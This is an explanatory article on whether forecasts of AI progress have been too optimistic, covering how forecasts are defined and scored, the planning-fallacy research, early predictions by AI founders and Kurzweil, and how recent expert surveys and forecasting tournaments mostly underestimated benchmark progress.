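# Optimism Bias in Forecasts of AI Progress and How It Spreads

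## What does it mean for an AI forecast to be too optimistic?

Optimism bias in AI forecasting is a systematic tendency to predict that AI will arrive sooner than it does, or be more capable than it turns out to be. People have predicted dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and company leaders, academics and users of prediction websites still do. Critics say these forecasters expect too much too soon, and that they take their expectations from one another rather than from evidence. The record only partly supports the first criticism. The dates in early forecasts of human-level AI were too early, but most of the recent forecasts of what AI would be able to do by a given date underestimated its progress.

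An AI forecast is too optimistic if it expects AI to arrive earlier or be more powerful than it turns out to be, whether or not the expected results are good. Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe in 2028 has made an optimistic forecast if AI that powerful doesn't arrive until 2040. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) uses the word this way when it describes predicted dates for AI as "likely to be biased toward optimism by roughly decades". The opposite tendency, expecting AI to arrive later or be weaker than it turns out to be, is pessimism bias.

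### Timelines and capability forecasts

Forecasters can predict when a given level of AI will arrive (a timeline), or what AI will be able to do or score on some test by a given date (a capability forecast).

A forecast needs to define what it predicts clearly enough that a stranger could check whether it came true. Many timelines concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, but forecasters draw the line in different places. AI Impacts describes two researchers who were asked about human-level AI in interviews. Pei Wang had in mind a system that processes information on roughly human principles, whatever its behaviour, while Nils Nilsson preferred to ask when AI could do about 80% of human jobs as well as people do. Their forecasts would have differed even if both had answered 2040.

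The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a narrower milestone, the Automated Coder. This is an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company, if it had to choose, would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In August 2026 the group added the condition that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A forecast with that condition is not wrong if a government slows the work down and the date passes.

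The most common yardstick for capability forecasts is the time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the evaluation group METR, describes. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% time horizon is shorter because it requires more reliable success. One version of GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

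A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long an AI can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The figure is also inexact, and one of its main authors complained in a January note for METR (2026) that many people overstate its precision. Since May 2026, METR has warned that it cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks, so a forecast of, say, 40 hours by a certain date may be hard to judge even after that date.

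### One forecast, several dates

A good timeline spreads probability over many years. People then squeeze it into one number, and much confusion follows from which number they pick.

*Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 Forethought essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, discusses a useful example from Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*. At the time, Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks had 2028 as the single most likely year, or mode. Yet he gave only a 27% chance that the milestone would come by then. His median, the date by which the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived, was 2030. His 80% range, which leaves a 10% chance on either side, ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

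The median date is later than the mode because the probability curve is lopsided. AGI cannot arrive in the past but could be delayed by decades, so the probability peaks in the next few years and then declines slowly. The average date is an even worse summary. The short post *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline* (2026) points out that anyone who gives some probability to AGI never arriving has no finite average date. Its author guesses that most people who say "two years" mean the median.

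When people predict the year AI will arrive, some mean the year it becomes more likely than not, while others, as AI Impacts noted, mean the year it seems almost certain. On Kokotajlo's curve, the predicted year is 2030 by the first meaning and after 2050 by the second, if "almost certain" means 90%.

Some press coverage has also confused a forecast's most likely year with its median. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the title named a year the writers thought was at or near the most likely one, not a year by which they were confident the predicted events would happen. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, several newspapers later compared that year with newer median dates. This made the writers' change of mind look larger than it was.

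### Bias, inaccuracy, overconfidence and wishful thinking

These four words describe different faults, and a forecaster can have one without the others. When a forecast goes wrong, critics tend to use whichever word comes to mind first.

If someone forecasts that three milestones will be reached in 2025, 2028 and 2030, the signed error of each forecast is the actual date minus the forecast date. A positive error means the forecast was too early.

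| Forecast | Arrival | Signed error (years) | Absolute error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2027 | +2 | 2 |
| 2028 | 2026 | −2 | 2 |
| 2030 | 2030 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | | 0 | 1.3 |

The mean signed error is zero and the mean absolute error, which ignores direction, is 1.3 years, so on this short record the forecaster is inaccurate but unbiased. A rival who forecast 2026, 2025 and 2029 for the same milestones would have been a year too early each time, with a mean signed error of +1 year and a mean absolute error of 1 year. The rival would be biased but more accurate. The sign needs care for capability forecasts, because a forecast was too pessimistic if the model scores higher than predicted.

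A forecaster is overconfident when their ranges are too narrow, wherever those ranges are centred. If a forecaster's 80% ranges are the right width, the true date should fall inside about four in five of them. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) reviewed studies in which people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained some unknown quantity. The true value should have fallen outside these ranges 2% of the time, but it typically did so more than 25% of the time. The miss rate was higher where people knew less. It was 28% for the distance between New Delhi and Peking, against 15% for the nearly equal distance between London and Tel Aviv. Weather forecasters, who can check their temperature forecasts the next day, set ranges of about the right width. Most people with AI timelines have had no practice with such quick feedback.

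Wishful thinking is a possible cause of forecasting errors. Anyone with a list of forecast dates and outcomes can calculate bias, inaccuracy and the miss rate of a range, but can't tell from the list what the forecasters wanted. Kahneman and Tversky also separated error from desire when they observed that people often underestimate how long a project will take, even when they face a penalty for doing so.

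### Scoring a probability

Many forecasts give no date, only a probability that something will happen by a deadline. The usual measure for these is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to each of three milestones by the end of 2026, and two of them happen. Each of those two costs (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. The one that did not happen costs (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. The average is 0.67 ÷ 3, or about 0.22. Answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25, so the forecaster did slightly better than a shrug. (Some scorers add the squared gaps for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles every figure.)

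Squaring removes the direction of the error. A forecaster who gave 90% to a milestone that failed to come was too optimistic, and one who gave 10% to a milestone that came was too pessimistic, but both score 0.81. Comparing the average stated probability with the share of events that happened shows which way a forecaster tends to err. In the example above, that is 70% against 67%, which is as close as three questions allow. Calibration is this match between probabilities and frequencies, checked at each level of confidence. Squared scores and calibration can be computed only for resolved questions, meaning those whose outcome is known, and few of the large questions about AI have resolved.

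### What the psychologists found

The idea of optimism bias came from psychology, where the classic experiments asked people about their own lives. In *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, Weinstein (1980) had 258 college students compare their own chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates'. Overall, they rated themselves more likely than average to experience good events and less likely to experience bad ones. That looks like a mistake, since a class as a whole cannot have better chances than its own average.

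People's tendency to rate their own risk as below average is weaker evidence of optimism than it looks, because it can arise without anyone making an error. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (Harris, de Molière and colleagues, 2017) imagines a population in which 6% will get lung cancer and everyone already knows their own fate. Asked to compare their risk with the average person's on a scale from −3 to +3, the 6% circle +3 and the other 94% circle −1. The average answer is −0.76, which a researcher would read as optimism even though everyone answered correctly. Harris and colleagues ran five studies that controlled for artefacts of this sort and found no remaining optimism. Their objection applies to this method of comparison, not to studies that check predictions against what later happened.

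Kahneman and Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for the habit of underestimating how long a project will take despite long experience of overruns. They attributed it to an "internal approach", in which planners think through the steps of the current project and neglect how long similar projects took. A building finishes on time only if there is no strike, no late delivery and no freak weather. If ten such mishaps each have a 5% chance and are independent, the chance of at least one is about 40%, which is higher than it feels to most planners.

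Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked students close to finishing an honours thesis to predict when they would finish. On average the students expected to need 33.9 more days and took 55.5, a signed error of almost 22 days. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had given as their best estimate. When the students assumed that everything would go as badly as possible, most of the bias disappeared, and their predictions were on average only about 7 days too early. But the predictions were no more accurate, because the average absolute error stayed at around 23 days.

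In another experiment, which is more relevant to AI, Buehler and colleagues asked 123 observers to predict when other students would finish a computer assignment. The students doing the work guessed 1.3 days too early, while the observers, who knew each student's deadline and prediction, guessed 1.7 days too late. Nearly half of the observers mentioned the student's past record when explaining their guess, compared with 2.4% of the students.

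Most people who forecast AI are observers, predicting the progress of laboratories where they don't work. The experiment probably does not carry over directly to them, though if it did, their predicted dates would tend to be too late. Buehler and colleagues expected observers to guess too early whenever a task takes longer than earlier ones did. A computer assignment also has a known end and a history of similar assignments, whereas Kahneman and Tversky classed the date of a cure for leukaemia among problems with little or no relevant history, and AGI looks more like the cure. Weinstein's result applies even less directly, because it concerns good and bad events in a person's own life, and forecasters disagree about whether AGI would be good or bad. The planning fallacy fits best where people judge their own work, as when a company leader predicts the date of the company's next system or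 a programmer misjudges how much time an AI tool saves.

### Missed deadlines and early warnings

An unbiased forecaster misses half of all median dates, so one miss is weak evidence of bias. Suppose a biased forecaster would miss 80% of such dates. Someone who initially considers "biased" and "unbiased" equally likely should put the chance of bias at about 62% after one miss. Five misses out of five would raise it to 91%, provided that the forecasts are independent. AI forecasts rarely are, because one chip shortage could delay every milestone.

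If the date was a most likely year, a miss may be even weaker evidence of optimism bias. On Kokotajlo's curve from early 2026, there was a 73% chance that the milestone would not arrive by the end of the most likely year. Ord worries that the public will write off a whole community when a year it has heard about passes without the milestone. The worry is fair, but a forecast as broad as 2027 to beyond 2050 is very hard to prove wrong, whether the forecaster is careful or biased.

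Revising a forecast does not show that the earlier one was wrong, because the size and direction of its error can be calculated only once the milestone arrives. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2027 to the end of 2030 during 2025, according to the AI Futures Project's own record. Some headlines treated the delay as a refutation. By November 2026, Kokotajlo and his coauthors expected a related milestone, an AI that could replace a company's human researchers, to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

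An early date also doesn't show that the forecaster wants it to come true. Ord observes that AI's boosters and the people who fear it as a threat to human survival both talk a great deal about short timelines. Wishful thinking would lead someone who is afraid to give a later date. But fear may also distort a forecast. Harris and colleagues found in two of their studies that people overestimated the chance of severe outcomes relative to neutral ones. A person may also stress an early date without thinking it likely, much as a town should prepare for a 20% chance that a nearby volcano erupts. Ord gives about a one in five chance that AI transforms the world within five years, with a median of 2038, and could pass for an early forecaster or a fairly late one depending on which figure is quoted.

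## Were forecasts made before 2020 too early?

The best-known early forecasts of human-level AI were decades too early. Few people published dates before 2020, and those who did were unusual, so it is harder to show that forecasters as a group predicted dates that were too early. AI researchers' 2016 forecasts of narrower achievements erred about equally in both directions over the next six years.

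### What the founders predicted

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, gave a talk at a banquet of operations researchers, which Simon and Newell (1958) published in *Heuristic Problem Solving*. He made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it. A computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem", and one would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements.

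The chess prediction is the easiest to score. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) recounts that IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, 30 years after the deadline. Whether the music prediction came true depends on which critics one asks, and a computer in Illinois was already composing in 1957. Simon never accepted that the predictions had failed. In an email exchange with a computer scientist (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again.

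In his most quoted forecast, Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would "be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, checked the original passage and doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. But people can keep a comparative advantage even where machines can do every job, so this doesn't settle what he meant. On either reading, the machines Simon forecast did not exist by 1980.

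Marvin Minsky, another founder, made a vaguer forecast in 1961, when he was 33. He said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his generation's lifetime. He died in 2016, but the word "may" makes the forecast almost impossible to prove wrong. In 1967 he wrote more boldly that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation is 30 years, that forecast had proved wrong by 1997. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years.

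The most extreme quotation from the period is probably unreliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that within three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". Minsky denied saying it. Muehlhauser found other reasons to distrust the article, which called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a robot could explore the moon for months when it could barely travel down a straight corridor.

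### Did the whole field expect AI soon?

Muehlhauser concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate it. Most early AI papers gave no date, and sceptics had less reason to publish one. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". At a 1961 panel, Minsky offered to bet that a computer of the day could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, and John Pierce of Bell Labs asked how long he would have to wait.

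The fiercest critic was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who attacked the field in a 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. Muehlhauser expected the report to be weak and concluded that it was largely right about the methods of the 1960s. But Dreyfus often overstated his case, calling something impossible for a digital computer when he meant that it was impossible for the symbolic programs of the time. Taken literally, those claims were too pessimistic, because today's language models run on digital computers. The librarian Mortimer Taube made a plainer mistake in 1961, when he argued that translation needs an intuition computers cannot have.

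The best evidence of what ordinary researchers thought is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence in computers within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. Those 50 years ended in 2022, so roughly six in ten gave answers that have proved too early. They were still much more cautious than Simon and Minsky. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* puts the survey's median at 50 years, longer than the 20 to 40 years common in surveys since 2005.

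The boom of the early 1980s was driven mainly by investors' excitement about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow jobs such as configuring computer orders, rather than about human-level AI. In the main collection of forecasts that give a date for human-level AI, Muehlhauser found only three published between 1971 and 1992. At a 1984 panel, senior researchers warned their colleagues that inflated expectations could end in an "AI winter".

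### Ninety-five dated predictions

Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began that collection by searching the literature since 1950 and gathering 257 predictions about AI. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed the 95 that gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance, the midpoint of a range, or the median answer of a panel. If a forecaster dated only a partial or superintelligent AI, Armstrong used that date unchanged.

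The predicted dates for AI were often 50 years apart, but many predictions clustered at 16 to 25 years ahead. That range included 21 of the 62 predictions labelled "expert" and 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert". Armstrong and Sotala thought the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed looked much like the rest. They concluded that experts had shown no special skill and that recent forecasts probably shared the faults of the failed ones.

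The first of these conclusions rested on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the "expert" column recorded how a forecaster had justified a prediction, not who the forecaster was. Some people, including Good and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, acknowledged the mistake. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecasters' actual fields:

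| Forecasters | 10–25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

People working on AGI gave some of the earliest dates, perhaps because those who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. Armstrong still saw a preference for dates 10 to 25 years away in every group of forecasters except "others", though he called the data "incredibly sparse".

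AI Impacts identifies a subtler flaw in the comparison with failed predictions, a selection effect. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2010, all three groups of 10-year predictions have failed, but only two groups of 20-year predictions and one group of 30-year predictions. The failures skew towards short forecasts, even though people forecast the same way each time. If the failures in a real dataset resemble the whole dataset, the older and newer forecasts probably differed. The resemblance that worried Armstrong and Sotala is therefore weak evidence that recent forecasters repeat old mistakes.

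AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* compared old and new forecasts, using 65 predictions that remained after it removed duplicates, survey summaries and other doubtful entries and added some missing predictions. Forecasters before and after 2000 expected AI to be a similar number of years away. This may mean that they were ignoring new evidence, although it can also be rational to keep predicting the same distance. The six predictions from before 1980 were all shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each independently had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance of all six doing so would be 1 in 64. But the early forecasters were not independent. In 1961, Minsky said he believed Simon and his colleagues shared his view.

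The later forecasters weren't a cross-section of the field either. Muehlhauser traced 46 of the 65 predictions to three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and interviews conducted in 2011 and 2012. One of those futurists had co-founded the institute that paid for the collection. People who volunteer a prediction may also have more exciting views than people who answer a questionnaire. AI Impacts found that around half of the surveys it checked gave later dates than public statements by similar people, typically by about a decade.

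### Do people predict AI just before they die?

One popular explanation for early dates is the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people predict an exciting technology will arrive in the last years of their own lives, just in time for them to benefit. The writer Kevin Kelly proposed it in 2007. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces it to an informal study by the computer scientist Pattie Maes, for which nobody kept the data. Maes looked at people who predicted that humans would be able to copy their minds into computers, and found that the dates fell around each person's seventieth birthday.

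If the law held for human-level AI, a forecaster of 30 would expect to wait about 50 years and a forecaster of 70 about ten, so age and predicted waiting time would have a strong negative correlation. AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017, practically none. Armstrong and Sotala estimated the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of their predictions and found that only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. Hope could still affect forecasts in other ways, and AI Impacts suggests that the law may apply better to technologies that would directly save the forecaster's life, such as copying minds.

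### How the 2016 survey fared

Researchers can learn more from forecasts whose dates have passed. In 2016 Grace asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 narrow milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school essay. For each milestone, they gave the dates by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success.

Levermore (2023) judged that AI had publicly reached ten of the milestones by February 2023. The researchers' probabilities add up to about nine, so as a group they got the overall pace almost right. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.21. It would have been 0.27 if they had expected everything to take one and a half times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything to come one and a half times as fast. A score of 0.21 is modest, since giving each milestone a 31% chance would have matched it, though choosing 31% would have required knowing in advance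 how many would happen. Shuffling the researchers' dates among the milestones raised the score to 0.31, so they did have some sense of the order.

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared the median dates with the outcomes and counted six forecasts as too early and six as too late. The researchers had expected AI to beat the best players at Angry Birds and StarCraft by 2020, but it still hadn't when he graded the forecasts. Some other forecasts were four or five years too late. For example, the researchers expected AI to write simple Python programs in 2026, and it could do so in 2021. These verdicts depend on the grader. Alexander counted writing a high-school essay as achieved in 2023, exactly on time, while Levermore marked it as not yet achieved.

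Alexander suspects that the researchers were partly lucky. They gave very different answers to two questions that meant nearly the same thing. Their median forecast was 2061 for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 for when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. He thinks many respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, regardless of when they are asked, and that the numbers they chose in 2016 happened to be about right.

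Both gradings also stopped after six or seven years, so forecasts for distant dates could only have come true early or still be pending. Some of those forecasts later turned out to be far too pessimistic. For example, the researchers' median date for AI proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal was 2066, but AI was doing so by 2026.

### Grading Ray Kurzweil

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong had nine volunteers rate the 172 predictions for 2009. They rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group of volunteers was harsher, at 30% and 57%. Kurzweil himself counted 127 out of 147 as correct.

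Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse. Thirty-four volunteers assessed 105 of them, and Slashdot reported that the volunteers rated 24% true or weakly true and 67% false or weakly false. Most of the predictions said a technology would be in use by then, so a false one usually means that Kurzweil expected the technology too soon.

In *Futurist predictions*, Luu graded a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions and found 7% correct. He blames a habit of assuming exponential growth and rounding figures up to fit it. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil said life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually, and predicted that the annual gain would exceed a year within a decade. The actual annual gain in the United States was about 0.2 years.

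Scores range from 7% to Kurzweil's own 86% partly because graders used different lists of predictions and partly because they treated vague or easy statements differently. One volunteer rated a prediction that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel as false, and the next one, that local roads would still be mostly conventional, as true. Each counted as one prediction. Many of the failed predictions had little to do with AI. The five 2019 predictions that every assessor rated false were all about virtual reality or three-dimensional images of distant people. A commenter on Armstrong's assessment thought Kurzweil had been much better on software than on hardware and biology.

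### Forecasts that are still open

Until human-level AI exists, the only forecasts of its arrival that anyone can score are those whose dates have passed, and all of them will count as too early. This would be true even if forecasters as a group were unbiased or tended to predict dates that were too late. So it is only weak evidence of bias that all 15 failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's collection were too early.

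The median date in that collection, by Armstrong's method, was 2030. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, about half of the 95 predictions will have been too early and half too late. If it arrives in 2050, the median prediction will have been 20 years too early.

In 2015, AI Impacts estimated that predictions of human-level AI were decades too optimistic, basing this largely on differences between groups of forecasters. It estimated that choosing optimistic groups made the predicted dates about two decades earlier, and that using public statements instead of surveys made them less than one decade earlier. But a difference between groups does not show which group is right. In AI Impacts' version of the collection, the median date predicted since 2000 was 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers. If human-level AI arrives before 2042, the AGI researchers will have been closer,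 even though they were the group assumed to be too optimistic.

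## Have expert surveys and forecasting tournaments since 2021 been too early or too late?

Most of these forecasts were too late or too low. Since 2021, several organisations have asked AI researchers, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-run political and economic questions) to predict what AI would achieve within the next few years. On most of the AI questions that have resolved, AI did better than the median forecast. The exceptions include questions about a popular programming test and the share of Americans who worry most about technology.

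### The first contest

In August 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI would reach on four standard tests, or benchmarks, by 30 June of each of the next four years. The two most notable were MATH, which uses problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU, which uses multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level. Between 60 and 70 people made forecasts on the platform Hypermind, which offered $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark.

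| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool AI | 70.4% | 66.6% |

When the contest began, AI's best score on MATH was 6.9%. Within a year it had almost reached the 52% that forecasters expected for June 2025. The scores on both MATH and MMLU were above the forecasters' 90% ranges. Forecasters were too optimistic only about progress on the altered images.

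The MATH error was so large partly because of luck. Google announced Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%, on the day the forecasts came due. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) put the previous record at about 7%, so if Google had announced Minerva a day later, the 12.7% forecast would have counted as slightly too optimistic. But timing doesn't explain everything. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, to predict the MATH score in 2026. The group gave only about a one in four chance that AI would by then do better than Minerva already had.

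For the second year, Steinhardt published his own forecasts. By June 2023, AI had scored 69.6% on MATH, slightly below his median forecast, and somewhat above his median on MMLU. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well as he did. The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH but were again far too low on MMLU. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites the contest as evidence that AI experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress. That fits the first year better than the second, when Steinhardt, an expert who had just been surprised, made forecasts that were not clearly too high or too low overall.

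Steinhardt suspects that effort also made a difference. The low expert estimates he heard in the first year came from hallway conversations, but in the second year experts wrote down probabilities and could win a little money. The rules also mattered, because the contest did not allow calculators. Soon after the 2023 deadline, researchers reported 84.3% on MATH for a version of GPT-4 that could run code.

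### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to change each other's minds where they disagreed. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that participants had given to what AI went on to achieve:

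| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics competition for school students, in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance. If they were well calibrated, events they considered that unlikely would happen about once in 43 cases. One such event is only weak evidence of poor calibration, but all four outcomes here were better than they expected. The experts' forecasts were closer but also underestimated progress.

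Steinhardt reports that in the tournament's first stage, some superforecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of scoring above 55% on MATH in 2024. Minerva had reached 50% at about the time they were answering, and he thinks they missed it. They raised their forecasts in the final stage. Another participant commented on Steinhardt's post that they had skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score months before the public did. Forecasters outside the leading companies were partly predicting results that a few people had already seen.

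The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but both they and the experts were too optimistic about two other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper by 2024, with median forecasts of $4.50 a kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 0.32 million tonnes a year, and experts expected 0.60 million. The machines removed 0.01 million, about a thirtieth of what the superforecasters expected.

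The experts predicted faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Superior knowledge therefore probably doesn't fully explain their better AI forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions, and that both were clearly more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

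Neither group did well against simple rules. The institute found that individual forecasters failed to beat either a rule that nothing changes or a rule that the current trend continues. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat the trend rule.

This comparison covers all 38 questions, many of which were easy to forecast with the rules because they concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The comparison does not show that a trend line would have predicted an Olympiad gold. In Steinhardt's first year, a no-change forecast for MATH would have been 6.9%, even further from the actual result than the forecasters' 12.7%.

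### Forecasts for the end of 2025

The next group was much more excited about AI. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest invited readers to forecast the year's AI progress, and 421 people did. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. If people with short timelines also tend to overestimate AI test scores, this group's forecasts should have been too high.

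Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the best scores at the end of the year:

| Benchmark | Score before the forecast | Median forecast | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
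| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The two starting scores for SWE-bench and FrontierMath are from before and after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which happened while the survey was open. The timing makes the FrontierMath forecast less impressive than it looks. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before the announcement was a score that AI had already passed by the end of 2024. Going by the numbers in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, about two-thirds of participants answered after the announcement, and they had a far better starting point.

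SWE-bench is the clearest case of too much optimism. Forecasters reasoned that companies were competing hard on this benchmark and that scores usually climb quickly once they pass the middle of the range. Epoch AI found these arguments sound and was puzzled that the score stopped near 81%. Flawed questions probably don't explain it, since models had collectively solved 87% of the problems. *AI 2027* was also too optimistic, forecasting a score of 85% by mid-2025 when the actual best was 74.5%, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026).

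Forecasts for Cybench, a hacking test, were instead too low. Many forecasters thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because they would invite scrutiny. Others pointed to the test's difficulty and did not extrapolate from earlier scores.

The survey also included questions about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Forecasters underestimated AI's capabilities, or perhaps were too cynical about OpenAI, since some expected the company to understate the danger.

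Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores for 2025 than the other participants did. The two groups were about equally accurate. Those with later timelines did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Several AI Futures Project staff ranked near the top, but they did worst on SWE-bench and RE-Bench, where they had expected faster progress than occurred.

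### Forecasts for the end of 2026

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a regular survey that the Forecasting Research Institute has run since mid-2025. The panel (LEAP) includes computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. In its second round, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public took part.

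Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, scored its forecasts and his own in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more bullish than most of the panel. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest's readers had forecast 40% for the end of 2025, and they made that forecast months before Todd made his. An organiser's choice of forecasters can matter more than how recent their information is.

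The panel's forecasts were also too low for the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. In late 2025 the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, matching the forecast for 2030 about five years early. Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025.

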